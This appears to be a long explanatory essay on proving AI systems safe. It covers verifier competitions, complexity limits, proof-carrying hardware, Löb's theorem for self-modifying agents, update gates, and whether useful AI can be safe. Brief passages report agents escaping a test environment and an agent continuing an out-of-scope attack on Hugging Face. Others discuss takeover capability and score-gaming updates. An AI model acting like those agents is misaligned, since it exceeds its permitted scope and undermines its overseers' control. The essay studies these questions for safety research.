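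A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer questions. This result may be an advance or a mistake. The competition accepts a claim that a property holds unless another verifier produces a valid counterexample, and this question set contains almost no images with known counterexamples. The set's proposers warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers.

Another entrant, SobolBox, reports that a property holds when sampling and a search for extreme outputs find no violation. These reports are empirical induction, and the tool's author calls them unsound. The competition accepted 204 of them and marked two of SobolBox's answers wrong.

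Verifiers that aim for real proofs make mistakes too. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 answers marked as wrong. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers produced it in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code. That record is good evidence that Vibecheck is sound, but doesn't prove it. The organisers hope eventually to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

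Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic. In a common 16-bit number format, a counter that adds 2 at every step gets stuck at 4,096, because the format cannot represent 4,098 and rounds it down. A proof that the counter eventually passes 5,000, though correct for whole numbers, would be wrong about a computer using this format. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the details of a computer's arithmetic can affect whether an input very close to the limit counts as a violation.

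The sentence classifiers come closest to the way chatbots work. A language model turns a sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network uses them to decide, for instance, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The developers generated rewordings of each sentence and drew the smallest box containing the points given by their numbers. A proof covers every point in the box, including points that match no sentence, but another rewording may fall outside it. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

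### How far this is from leading language models

The companies behind the leading language models rarely publish the models' sizes, but Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, has about 200 times as many parameters as VGGNet16 and 350,000 times as many as the larger vision transformer. The properties to be verified also cover more inputs. "The answer stays the same if the pixels change slightly" applies only to images close to a given picture, while "the model never reveals the password" applies to every prompt.

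Even describing the inputs is difficult. If the specification covers all texts up to some length and the verifier has access only to the model's outputs, in the worst case it must try every text, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out. A feasible proof therefore needs a set of inputs with a compact description and a way to reason about the whole set at once.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a region of this kind for small language models. For each word in a sentence, the region contains the vectors of all its synonyms and every point between them. They then prove, one layer at a time, how far a more readable replacement for part of the layer can differ from the original. They concede that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". At each layer they build a new region from the values that particular inputs produce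 there, instead of following the original region through the network, so the single-layer proofs don't combine into a proof about the model's answer.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves bounds on attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 12 layers and 124 million parameters. This is progress because it covers operations inside a language model that people once used. But researchers are still far from being able to prove that today's leading models never show a given harmful behaviour on any prompt.

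### Why no method is fast for every network

Some of this difficulty will remain however good verifiers become. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a specification is NP-complete, even for simple specifications made up of linear conditions on the inputs and outputs. A proposed violation is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

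The reason is that a ReLU network can represent a logic puzzle. Let each input stand for a statement that is true (1) or false (0), and take a clause such as "A or not B or C". The expression

$$1 - \text{ReLU}\bigl(1 - a - (1-b) - c\bigr)$$

equals 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 if none is. Adding up these expressions counts the true clauses. To exclude fractions between 0 and 1, a second output adds up $x - \text{ReLU}(2x-1)$ for all inputs $x$, which is 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. An input that makes every clause true and the second output 0 exists if and only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle.

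The competition included 100 networks that encode puzzles in a similar way, with up to 100 statements each. Four verifiers solved them all, which shows that many individual cases are manageable even though the general problem is NP-complete.

The problem is harder still for transformers that take inputs of any length. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study transformers with unique hard attention, in which each position reads only the best-matching position and a fixed rule breaks ties. The transformer accepts or rejects each text. If "accept" stands for harmful behaviour, the safety question is whether it accepts any text at all. They prove that this question is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with exponential memory. Under standard assumptions, the worst cases take doubly exponential time.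 Deciding whether two such transformers accept the same texts is just as hard.

The proof uses texts that record a long computation. Each square of a Turing machine's tape carries its address in binary, so $N$ bits are enough for $2^N$ squares, and a fairly small transformer can use attention to check the record. The shortest text it accepts may have a length on the order of $2^{2^N}$. Ignoring constants, for $N = 10$ this length is a number with 309 digits, so the text would be too long to write down and no test could find it.

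The theorem holds for exact fractions and for numbers with a fixed number of bits, provided that the computer always does the arithmetic in the same order. But it concerns inputs of unlimited length, which a model with a limited prompt never reads. Real models also use a weighted average over many positions, and they write text instead of only accepting or rejecting it. Like the undecidability theorems, this is a worst-case result.

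Filtering prompts doesn't avoid the problem in general either. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Ball and colleagues (2026) reached another worst-case result by constructing language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

### The case for running only what people can prove safe

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes running powerful AI systems only if they provably meet human specifications. All software would be proof-carrying code, and secure hardware would not run anything whose proof failed. In one scenario, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it with drones. Under the proposal, the chips would not run an uncertified design program, the laboratory's machine would not make the DNA, and the drones would not take off.

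The main attraction of formal verification is that nobody has to trust whoever writes the proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, even though finding one can be extremely hard. A checker for the proof language Metamath takes 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. A sound checker rejects any supposed proof of a false statement, however intelligent the AI that wrote it, so an untrustworthy AI could write both a program and its safety proof, as long as people control the specification and the checker.

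Tegmark and Omohundro suggest using AI to turn what a neural network has learned into ordinary code and then deploying that code, since they don't expect people to verify large networks directly. They think the code could perform as well as the network, because neural networks are better than other software at learning but not at running what they have learned.

Nobody has done this for a leading language model. Ladner and Althoff found that even readable stand-ins for single layers of GPT-2 were less accurate for later layers. But if people run the verified code instead of the network, a poor match between the two makes the code less useful without invalidating its safety proof.

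*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general framework with three parts. A world model describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies a checkable proof that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. The guarantee may limit the probability of harm rather than rule it out entirely.

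Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the only path to controllable AI. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, under which a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every structure that satisfies them. Because computers have a finite number of states, Tegmark and Omohundro infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find.

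This inference is correct for a closed machine with a finite number of states and known rules, and it doesn't need Gödel's completeness theorem, because a list of all the reachable states would be a proof. But the list may be too long to write down, so the lack of a usable proof doesn't show that a violation exists. The inference fails for systems without a limit on their memory, such as the program described earlier that searches for a proof of 0 = 1. The completeness theorem implies only that this program does harm in some strange structure that also satisfies the axioms, after an "infinitely large" number of steps, which no real computer can reach.

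### Choosing the right rule

The proof about the counter would not help if the dangerous number were 1,002, which the counter reaches after 501 steps. For AI systems, choosing the right rule is much harder. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues that human values conflict and change over time, partly because AI influences them. In one of its examples, an AI system helps a drug company improve a protein interaction. If a new pathogen is later found to rely on a closely related interaction, the same help may become dangerous, even though the request and the system have not changed.

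Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with rules that are much easier to state than "don't harm humanity", such as a rule that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Another proposal is that AI should follow principles that people have agreed on through a fair process, but someone would then have to define a fair process. Starting with simple rules seems better, because they matter even if nobody ever defines harm. When OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment in July 2026, they broke a simple rule about which computers they could reach.

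Simple rules leave gaps, though. A rule that checks only credentials would admit someone who tricked an employee into revealing a password. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) examined attacks that mislead AI agents about their context, and argued that fixed policies either let such attacks through or block legitimate requests. Rules for individual agents may also fail to prevent harm from their combined actions. If 1,000 agents each send a website at most ten requests a second, the website may still receive 10,000 requests a second.

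### Modelling the world and its starting state

To prove a rule about a machine's output, people need to model only the machine. For example, proving that a DNA synthesiser makes nothing without a valid signature requires a model of its electronics and software. To prove that a new molecule is harmless, people would also need a precise model of the human body, which nobody has.

Supporters of proof-based safety reply that a model can be useful without being exact, as long as it errs on the side of caution. Suppose a proof about collision avoidance allows other aircraft to turn at any rate up to some maximum. The proof then covers every flight within that limit, and nobody has to predict what the pilots will do. A verifier's bounds work the same way because a proof about a set that is too large also covers the smaller set inside it. But if the model allows too much, such as aircraft changing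 direction instantly, no controller can be proved safe. Nobody knows of a model that is both cautious enough and narrow enough to support a useful proof about a persuasive AI system that talks to millions of people.

Even with a perfect model of how a system changes, a proof also depends on the system's starting state. If the counter starts at 1 instead of 0, it reaches 1,001 after 500 steps, although every step follows the rule. In a physical device, an attacker can tamper with the starting state. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack in which someone adds a hidden component to a chip during manufacture. Repeating a rare instruction gradually charges the component until it gives the attacker access. A proof about the chip's official design doesn't cover the altered chip.

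Tegmark and Omohundro propose secure manufacturing, several sensors that check one another, and devices that erase their secret keys if someone tampers with them. These measures make attacks harder, but each relies on assumptions about what an attacker can do. They list provable tamper detection, reliable sensors and limits on the errors of physical models among the problems researchers still have to solve.

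### The length of proofs

Fast checking doesn't help if the proof is enormous. A checker that reads a thousand trillion lines a second would need about 40 million years for a proof with $2^{100}$ lines. The results on ReLU networks suggest that some long proofs are unavoidable. The input that breaks the rule is always a short proof that a network is unsafe. But if the complexity classes NP and coNP differ, as most theorists believe, no efficient checker can verify every safe network from a short proof.

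People have had to write long proofs even for software designed to be verified. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) reports about 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C code. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to take over such work, and they point out that dividing a proof into parts can greatly reduce the search. A search that has to try $2^{40}$ possibilities (about a trillion) for a whole proof may need to try only about two million if the proof is split into two halves of $2^{20}$ each. But someone first has to find the right intermediate statement to prove, which is as hard as finding a good invariant.

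Later work partly supports their optimism. AI tools now write invariants and even competitive verifiers, as *ConVer* and Vibecheck show. Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. Ladner and Althoff retrained a stand-in for one layer of GPT-2 this way, which reduced the proven limit on its error by about 90 per cent.

But such training can make a network less accurate. One of the competition's question sets comes from image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen trained to be easier to verify. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 2 levels out of 255 in each colour value classified 83.5 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly, and the winning verifier could prove that 66 per cent would still be classified correctly after any such change. A network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8 levels classified about 57 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly, and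 the verifier could prove the same for about 35 per cent under those larger changes. Across six networks of this kind, the verifier left 2,994 of 60,000 questions unresolved after spending 1,000 seconds on each.

### Programs on paper and programs on machines

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer made a more fundamental objection. He argued that nobody can prove the correctness of a program running on a physical machine. A proof derives its conclusion from axioms. On an abstract machine, "add 2" adds 2 by definition, but on a physical machine the instruction causes electrical events, and only observation can show that these normally add 2. A proof about the physical machine therefore holds only if the machine behaves as the axioms state. If it does, the counter never equals 1,001. But if a stray particle flips the counter's last bit early on, an even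 number becomes odd and the counter may reach 1,001.

Computer scientists wrote angry letters about Fetzer's article. Some replied that verification had never promised certainty about hardware. They accepted his logic but denied that it threatened the practice. Others respond by extending proofs from the program to the compiler that translates it and to the design of the processor. This removes some assumptions but always leaves others. The 2009 proof about seL4, for example, depended on the compiler, the start-up code and the hardware being correct.

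Fetzer's point counts against some of the stronger claims for proof-based safety. Tegmark and Omohundro write that violating a contract enforced by their hardware would be "provably physically impossible". But people could prove only that a violation is impossible in a model of the hardware. Whether a particular chip matches the model is an empirical question, and an attacker will look for ways it doesn't.

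A completed proof establishes that a behaviour never occurs in the formal model in any case the specification covers. It supports the same conclusion about the real machine only as far as the model is accurate, but it still provides far more than a test record, because nobody has to sample the covered cases. Developers can then focus their tests on the assumptions, for example by measuring how often the memory makes errors. If the proof is sound and they are 99 per cent sure that all the assumptions hold, they can be at least 99 per cent sure that the machine never shows the behaviour in the covered cases.

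## Proofs about systems that change themselves

A proof that a program is safe covers only that program. If an AI agent rewrites its own code or builds a replacement, the new version needs its own proof. *Tiling Agents* describes agents that create similar or slightly better versions of themselves, which then do the same. It examines how the original agent can trust that later ones will keep goals like its own.

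A safety guarantee that covers every generation needs a proof by mathematical induction. People first prove that the original agent is safe. Before handing over, each agent must then prove that its successor is safe and that the successor will apply the same standard to its own successor. Without the second condition, a safe successor could install an unsafe one. With both, the guarantee extends to every later generation, and people don't have to inspect each new agent.

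Proving that a self-modifying agent will never perform a forbidden operation B is easy if one part of the agent never changes. Suppose every action and every update has to go through a small module that blocks B and rejects any update that would alter or bypass the module. One short proof then covers every later version of the agent, however much the rest of the code changes. Proving safety is harder when no simple rule identifies the safe actions, because safety then depends on the agent's own reasoning.

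### Löb's theorem and the trust principle

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that act only on proofs. Such an agent takes an action only after finding a proof, in a fixed theory T, that the action is safe. Assume that T is consistent and includes basic arithmetic. The agent wants to build a faster successor that also acts only on proofs in T. It can't list the successor's future actions, because it doesn't know what situations will arise or what proofs a faster agent will find. So it has to reason in general terms:

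1. The successor takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes is safe.

The agent can establish the first statement by reading the successor's code. The second, which we can call the trust principle, looks harmless, since the agent already relies on T for everything it does. But T can't prove it, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. As *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states it, if T proves "if T proves X, then X", then T proves X. With $\Box X$ for "T proves X" and $\vdash$ for "proves", this is

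$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box X \to X), \text{ then } T \vdash X.$$

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves X, then X", and add "X is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory can then prove that T does not prove X. It thereby proves its own consistency, because T would prove X if adding "X is false" led to a contradiction. By Gödel's result, the enlarged theory is therefore inconsistent. This means that "X is false" contradicts T, so T proves X.

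Let X be "this action is safe". If T proved the trust principle for all actions, it would prove it for each one. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every action is safe, including blowing up the laboratory. A theory that proves only true statements about safety therefore can't prove the trust principle unless every action is safe. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

The first agent can check a successor's proof that one action is safe without relying on the trust principle. To hand over control, however, it must accept in advance every conclusion the successor might reach, as *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains. The paper adds that even before the change, the agent can't affirm that its own reasoning is sound. The agent therefore can't avoid the problem by staying the same, because it would still have to vouch for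 its own future proofs.

### No proof, no proof in T, and no safety

Löb's theorem rules out only those proofs in T of the successor's safety that rely on the trust principle. It doesn't show that safety can't be proved in some other way, or that no successor is safe. T can still prove that successors with the unchanging module are safe, because that proof doesn't depend on what the successors believe.

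The three-line argument above becomes a proof in a stronger theory, which consists of T plus the trust principle for T as a new axiom. People who believe what T proves about safety have little reason to reject this axiom. They can therefore prove the successor safe even though the agent can't, but their proof is only as reliable as their trust in T.

A successor may also be safe even if nobody has proved it. If everything that T proves about safety is true, then an agent that acts only on proofs in T is safe, and so are all its descendants that keep to the same rule. The obstacle makes such an agent too cautious rather than dangerous, because it will refuse to build a successor that is in fact safe.

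### Weaker successors and endless sequences

The obvious repair is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let $T_0$ be a theory, and let each $T_{n+1}$ consist of $T_n$ plus the trust principle for $T_n$. An agent that uses $T_{100}$ can prove that a successor using $T_{99}$ is safe, and that successor can do the same for one using $T_{98}$. After 100 handovers, the agent uses $T_0$ and can't approve another successor this way. Starting from $T_{1{,}000{,}000}$ might be enough for a system that will change itself at most a million times, but it doesn't give a guarantee for all generations. Each version can also prove less than the one before, which is a drawback in a system meant to improve itself.

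Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two ways to construct endless sequences of agents. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, each agent can use a proof to justify activating the next, and no agent's deductive power ever falls below a level fixed in advance. One of the constructions, parametric polymorphism, uses a symbol κ for a whole number that the theory never specifies. κ stands roughly for the number of levels of trust that remain. *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* explains that agents never discover anything about κ, including whether it has run out, so they can always build another agent of the same kind and can prove that they can.

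The tradeoff is a restriction on what the agents aim for. The discussion lists two types that can provably build successors like themselves. Satisficers accept any plan that is good enough, and "meliorizers" look for improvements on a fallback plan. Neither searches for the best possible plan, a search the discussion describes as unworkable.

Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox shows that too much trust can also cause problems. Suppose some agent in a sequence has to press a button, and each agent can either press it or leave it to its successor. An agent that fully trusts its successors reasons that the next one will either press the button or have a proof that a later one will, so it leaves the job to its successor. Every later agent reasons the same way, and none of them presses the button. A deadline solves this case, because the last agent before the deadline has no successor to leave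 the job to.

Formal models of belief run into the obstacle too. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) starts from three common assumptions about an ideal reasoner: it knows whatever follows from what it knows, it knows when it knows something, and it knows all the theorems of its logic. If the reasoner can also form sentences about its own knowledge, these assumptions lead to Löb's theorem, and several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid the inconsistency, but any such logic has to give something up, for example one of the three assumptions.

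It is unclear how much this work helps people build safe AI. A discussion of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, acknowledges that those who can build such a system may resolve the obstacle as a side effect of other work. It defends the research because precisely stated difficulties are rare and people learn more from attempting proofs than from purely verbal arguments.

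### Probability and goals in place of proof

An agent that reasons with probabilities can avoid the Löbian obstacle. It can be 99.9 per cent sure of "if T proves X, then X" because it is almost sure that T doesn't prove X, and still think X unlikely. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to such agents. Armstrong didn't prove that these agents can trust their successors, but Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Their agents use updateless decision theory, meaning they choose a plan for all possible observations in advance and don't reconsider it after each one.

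One of their assumptions concerns how well an agent knows its own future choices. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, a set of unsigned notes, relaxes this assumption and argues that an error in this knowledge adds to the error in the final result but doesn't grow along the way. According to the notes, this alone doesn't guarantee that an agent will preserve its properties.

Small errors matter more when there are many generations. If each handover has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one of 1,000 goes wrong is

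$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

An endless sequence of handovers could keep its total risk within 1 per cent if the first carried a risk of 0.5 per cent and the risk halved with each handover after that. Each agent would then need stronger evidence than its predecessor to justify a change. Proofs are attractive because a valid proof adds no risk beyond that of its assumptions, and all generations can share the same assumptions.

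*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) questions whether proofs have this advantage. It argues that an agent must assume how probable its observations are and how reliable its memory is before it can prove anything about its environment. Because these assumptions are arbitrary, the proofs are no more reliable than statistical calculations. This is a good objection to proofs about the outside world, but it applies less to proofs about a successor. The work accepts that agents can prove mathematical statements without such assumptions, and whether a successor's program checks proofs correctly is largely a mathematical question.

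Another line of research considers how agents would want to change themselves. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, 2016) concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of changing itself and judges the future by its current utility function. For example, an agent that values clean rooms would predict that a successor with other goals would clean less, so it would keep its goals. If it instead judged the future by whatever utility function it had by then, it could rewrite that function to assign maximum utility to doing nothing. The result assumes that agents can evaluate what a successor will do.

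### Gates that approve updates

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) examine whether an automatic procedure can do that evaluation. Their "gate" takes the current program p and a proposed update q, always finishes, and either approves or rejects the update. It is sound if it approves only improvements, and complete if it approves all of them.

They prove that no gate is both, using a simple score. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that p scores 0. Like the programs that defeat their checkers in earlier proofs, q can run the gate on itself and do the opposite of the verdict. It scores 0 if the gate approves it and 1 if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way.

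As Moser and colleagues acknowledge, this is close to Rice's theorem. They extend the result to a gate that only has to pick one improvement from a list of proposals whenever the list contains one. A similar construction defeats this gate even if it can read the code of the program that writes the list. Using random choices doesn't help. Keeping the gate's code secret makes a bad update harder to write but doesn't make the gate sound and complete. The theorems don't apply to gates that consult a human, though such gates may still be unreliable.

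A gate can be sound if it approves only updates that come with a proof of improvement. For example, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design from 2003, can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change raises its expected utility. But any such gate misses infinitely many improvements. Proving that q is better than p under the simple score requires proving that p scores 0. Sometimes p scores 0 only because it runs forever, and no procedure can confirm that in every case.

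Time limits restore both guarantees, but only for a limited score. If a gate runs every program on a finite list for a fixed number of steps, it can find any update that improves the score within that limit. The self-referential trick fails because an update that runs the whole gate can't finish in time. But a series of updates that each improve the limited score can make the system worse. Suppose a program solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the time limit. Each update makes one more task fast and breaks another:

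| Updates | Fast and correct | Slow but correct | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

All five updates pass the gate because each raises the measured score, while the true score falls by half. The induction is valid, but it proves the wrong property. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally testing with a longer time limit, which would reveal the lost abilities in this example.

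### Does a certified property persist?

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita draws a much broader conclusion, that an AI system can't be both truly general and certified to stay safe as it changes itself. For fixed systems, he relies on theorems by Rice, Gödel and Boris Trakhtenbrot, who proved in 1950 that no procedure can list all the statements that are true in every finite structure. Trakhtenbrot's method turns any Turing machine into a statement that is true in some finite structure exactly if the machine halts. So no procedure can confirm every true claim that a rule holds on all possible finite computers. But people usually want to verify one finite computer, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that this is decidable.

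For systems that change, he considers a fixed rule that turns every program into its next version. His main theorem makes three assumptions about the rule:

- The function that the next version computes depends only on the function that the current program computes, and not on how its code is written.
- A program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe, and so does its next version.
- Some safe program has an unsafe next version.

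The theorem states that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether the program and its next version have the same status, either both safe or both unsafe. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which applies because some programs keep their status and others don't. A program that never outputs anything keeps its status, while a safe program with an unsafe next version does not.

The proof is valid, but its assumptions limit where it applies. A program that does nothing is safe under a rule such as "never perform B". The proof doesn't need an assumption about such a program, however, because Rice's theorem only needs one function that keeps its status and another that doesn't. The assumption about code is more restrictive. When a system edits its own code, the result usually depends on how that code is written, so two programs that compute the same function may turn into very different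 ones.

Gumbau Mezquita then infers that no procedure can tell whether a program already known to be safe will have a safe next version, but his own example contradicts this. In it, "safe" means halting on every input. The next version gives the same answer as the current program on input 0 and loops forever on all other inputs, so it is never safe. If the current program is known to be safe, the answer is therefore always "not preserved", and no calculation is needed. The question is undecidable for programs in general only because no procedure can always tell which of them are safe to begin with.

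The inference does hold for some other rules of change. Suppose the next version ignores its own input, runs the current program on 0, 1, 2 and so on, and halts as soon as an answer is 1. Let the current program take a number n and answer 1 if a machine M halts within n steps and 0 otherwise. This program halts on every input, so it is safe. Its next version is safe if and only if M eventually halts, and no procedure can determine that for every M.

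Gumbau Mezquita also claims that, under his assumptions, people can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour eventually stops changing, which he regards as narrow rather than general. There is a simple counterexample, in which "safe" still means halting on every input. Each new version runs the previous program on inputs 0 and 1. If the two answers are the same number, the new version returns that number plus 1, whatever its own input. Otherwise it loops forever. This rule meets all three assumptions. Starting from a program that always returns 0, it produces one that always returns 1, then one that always returns 2, and so on. The behaviour never stops changing, yet induction proves that every version halts on every input. No procedure is right about every program, but Gumbau Mezquita wrongly infers from this that nobody can certify this sequence of programs.

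The programs in this counterexample are useless, and nobody knows whether people can find a similar proof for a powerful AI system that changes itself, but the theorem doesn't rule one out. The theorem also depends heavily on his definition of "general", which includes unrestricted self-modification. Under that definition, a system with fixed code that could do every human job would count as narrow. He concedes that the theorem may not apply if a system can make only a small, fixed set of permitted changes, at the cost of some ability to improve itself. The theorem doesn't address how much ability the system would lose, which is the important question for developers.

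Gumbau Mezquita argues that having one AI system supervise another doesn't help either. A supervisor able to judge a general AI would have to be general itself, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. He rejects weaker supervisors because they can inspect only part of a system's behaviour. But a small proof checker doesn't need to sample behaviour, and its designers don't have to let it modify itself.

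His theorem about testing is more convincing. Suppose a verifier tests each version of a system on a finite set of inputs, chosen in advance, and approves any version that passes. Then some sequence of versions behaves correctly on exactly those inputs and wrongly on all others, so the verifier approves every version even though all of them are unsafe. A single unannounced test would probably expose these versions, but it would probably miss versions that fail more rarely.

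Even a perfect check takes time, and a new version that starts work before the check finishes is acting without approval. Developers can avoid this by making the system wait for the result after every change, which is a serious drawback only if changes are frequent or checks are slow.

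## The claim that no AI can be both useful enough and safe

A small proof checker is safe because it can do very little. Some AI safety researchers hope for a system that is nearly as harmless but can do something far more important, such as solving alignment, the problem of making powerful AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. Others argue that no such system can exist, because any system able to solve alignment could also cause a catastrophe.

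A capability profile describes how good a system is at each of several kinds of task. The claim is that every profile sufficient for a given purpose is also sufficient for catastrophe. A single profile sufficient for that purpose but not for catastrophe would refute it.

"Dangerous" here means able to cause a catastrophe, so a system can be dangerous even if it never tries to cause one. The conclusion that no useful AI is safe therefore also depends on the premise that people can't rely on a system's motives.

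### A toy model with two abilities

Suppose each AI system has a research skill $r$ and an autonomy $a$, both between 0 and 1, where autonomy means the ability to carry out long plans without human help. A system is useful if $r \ge 0.7$. It is dangerous if $r \ge 0.6$ and $a \ge 0.5$. The profile $r = 0.8$, $a = 0.2$ is useful but not dangerous, so it refutes the claim.

If we add the premise that skill brings autonomy, so that $a \ge r - 0.1$ for every system, then every useful system has an autonomy of at least 0.6. That makes it dangerous, and the claim holds. If the premise is only that $a \ge r - 0.3$, the profile (0.8, 0.2) is still impossible, but (0.7, 0.4) is possible and refutes the claim again. In general, if autonomy can lag behind skill by at most $g$, the claim is true exactly when $g \le 0.2$. The argument therefore depends on how large $g$ is, and the statement that skill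 and autonomy "go together" is too vague to settle that.

The conclusion also depends on the thresholds. Suppose better computer security raises the autonomy needed to cause a catastrophe to 0.65. Then a system with a skill of 0.7 and an autonomy of 0.6 is useful and not dangerous, even under the stronger coupling premise. A system can also be useful and not dangerous if people choose an easier purpose that requires a skill of only 0.55, because a system with that skill isn't dangerous whatever its autonomy.

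If a malicious user can supply the autonomy that a system lacks, however, every available system with a skill of at least 0.6 is dangerous, and the claim holds without a coupling premise. Anyone who makes the claim therefore has to specify the purpose, the protective measures and who can use the system.

### Why skill and danger might come together

An AI system that solved alignment would probably have to outperform the best human experts at AI research and perhaps at philosophy. Defenders of the coupling premise argue that these abilities might be enough to take over the world, because AI systems work fast and many copies can run at once. They also expect such a system to understand its own motives. It would need to be good at reconciling competing aims, because human instructions contain conflicts and gaps, and it would spend the equivalent of years studying what drives AI systems. If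 its goals differed from its developers' goals, it would almost certainly notice.

This is a good argument that research skill brings self-knowledge, but a catastrophe also requires that the system's goals differ from what people want and that it can act on them successfully. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows that understanding people's intentions doesn't ensure compliance. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* quotes one of the agents as saying that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that it should continue, because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. The attack doesn't show that such agents could take over the world, which is much harder than breaking into one company.

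Defenders of the claim argue that a plan to have AI solve alignment implies that the AI's goals will differ from the ones its developers want. Developers who could already give a powerful AI the right goals wouldn't need its help. Critics reply that it may be much easier to align a system slightly better than human experts than one that far exceeds them, so the weaker system could help align the stronger one. The two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by "aligned". Defenders mean a system that fully shares human values, while critics mean one that robustly tries to do the safety research people ask for. The critics seem right about the narrower question of circularity, because the plan is circular only if both systems are equally hard to align.

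*What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a more general case that useful abilities are coupled with dangerous ones. One of its examples is a suggestion from senior figures in AI that a highly persuasive system could convince politicians to ban dangerous AI development. Although the system would only have to talk, persuading people who know its reputation and are on their guard would require it to model them in detail and plan around their reactions. Developers can't restrict these abilities to one use because they train such systems instead of designing them part by part. The supplement notes that nobody should be surprised if an AI trained to drive red cars can also drive blue ones.

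The comparison supports some coupling between skill and autonomy but doesn't establish how much. A system that drives red cars can probably drive blue ones, but it may be unable to land a plane. The toy model's result depends on whether autonomy can lag behind skill by more than 0.2, and the comparison gives no reason to think the largest possible lag is 0.1 rather than 0.3.

The supplement also discusses an AI that outputs only mathematical proofs, which an automatic checker then verifies. This looks safe, but it is hard to think of a theorem whose proof would stop another developer from building a dangerous AI. "I am safe to use" isn't a mathematical statement. A worldwide ban on every other kind of AI might work, but the protection would then come from the ban, and the proofs would add nothing. *If Anyone Builds It* objects to proposals that describe a system as narrow when discussing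 danger and as powerful when discussing usefulness. The objection is fair, because both judgments have to be about the same profile. But the supplement's general conclusion rests partly on a failure to find any plan that is both narrow and effective, which supports the conclusion without proving it.

Useful and harmful knowledge can also overlap within a single answer. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* gives the example of a model that builds a secure chat application and must not attack any software. The model recognises an unknown flaw in a popular cryptographic library and uses an unusual workaround to avoid the faulty function. It attacks nothing, but the workaround may show others where the flaw is. The paper also cites Mattsson and colleagues (2026), who show in a game-theoretic model that if an AI can't tell honest users from malicious ones, any advice that fully helps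 the honest users also helps the malicious ones. Developers can try to avoid this problem by checking who their users are, as OpenAI does when it gives only selected testers access to Astra's full cyber capabilities.

### Carlsmith's sweet spot

The claim denies that there is what the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls an "AI for AI safety sweet spot". In this sweet spot, AI systems are capable enough to radically improve people's ability to build AI safely, measure its risks or hold back its development, but disempowering humanity is not an option for them, given the countermeasures in place. The second condition concerns what the systems can do, so it doesn't require anyone to trust their motives.

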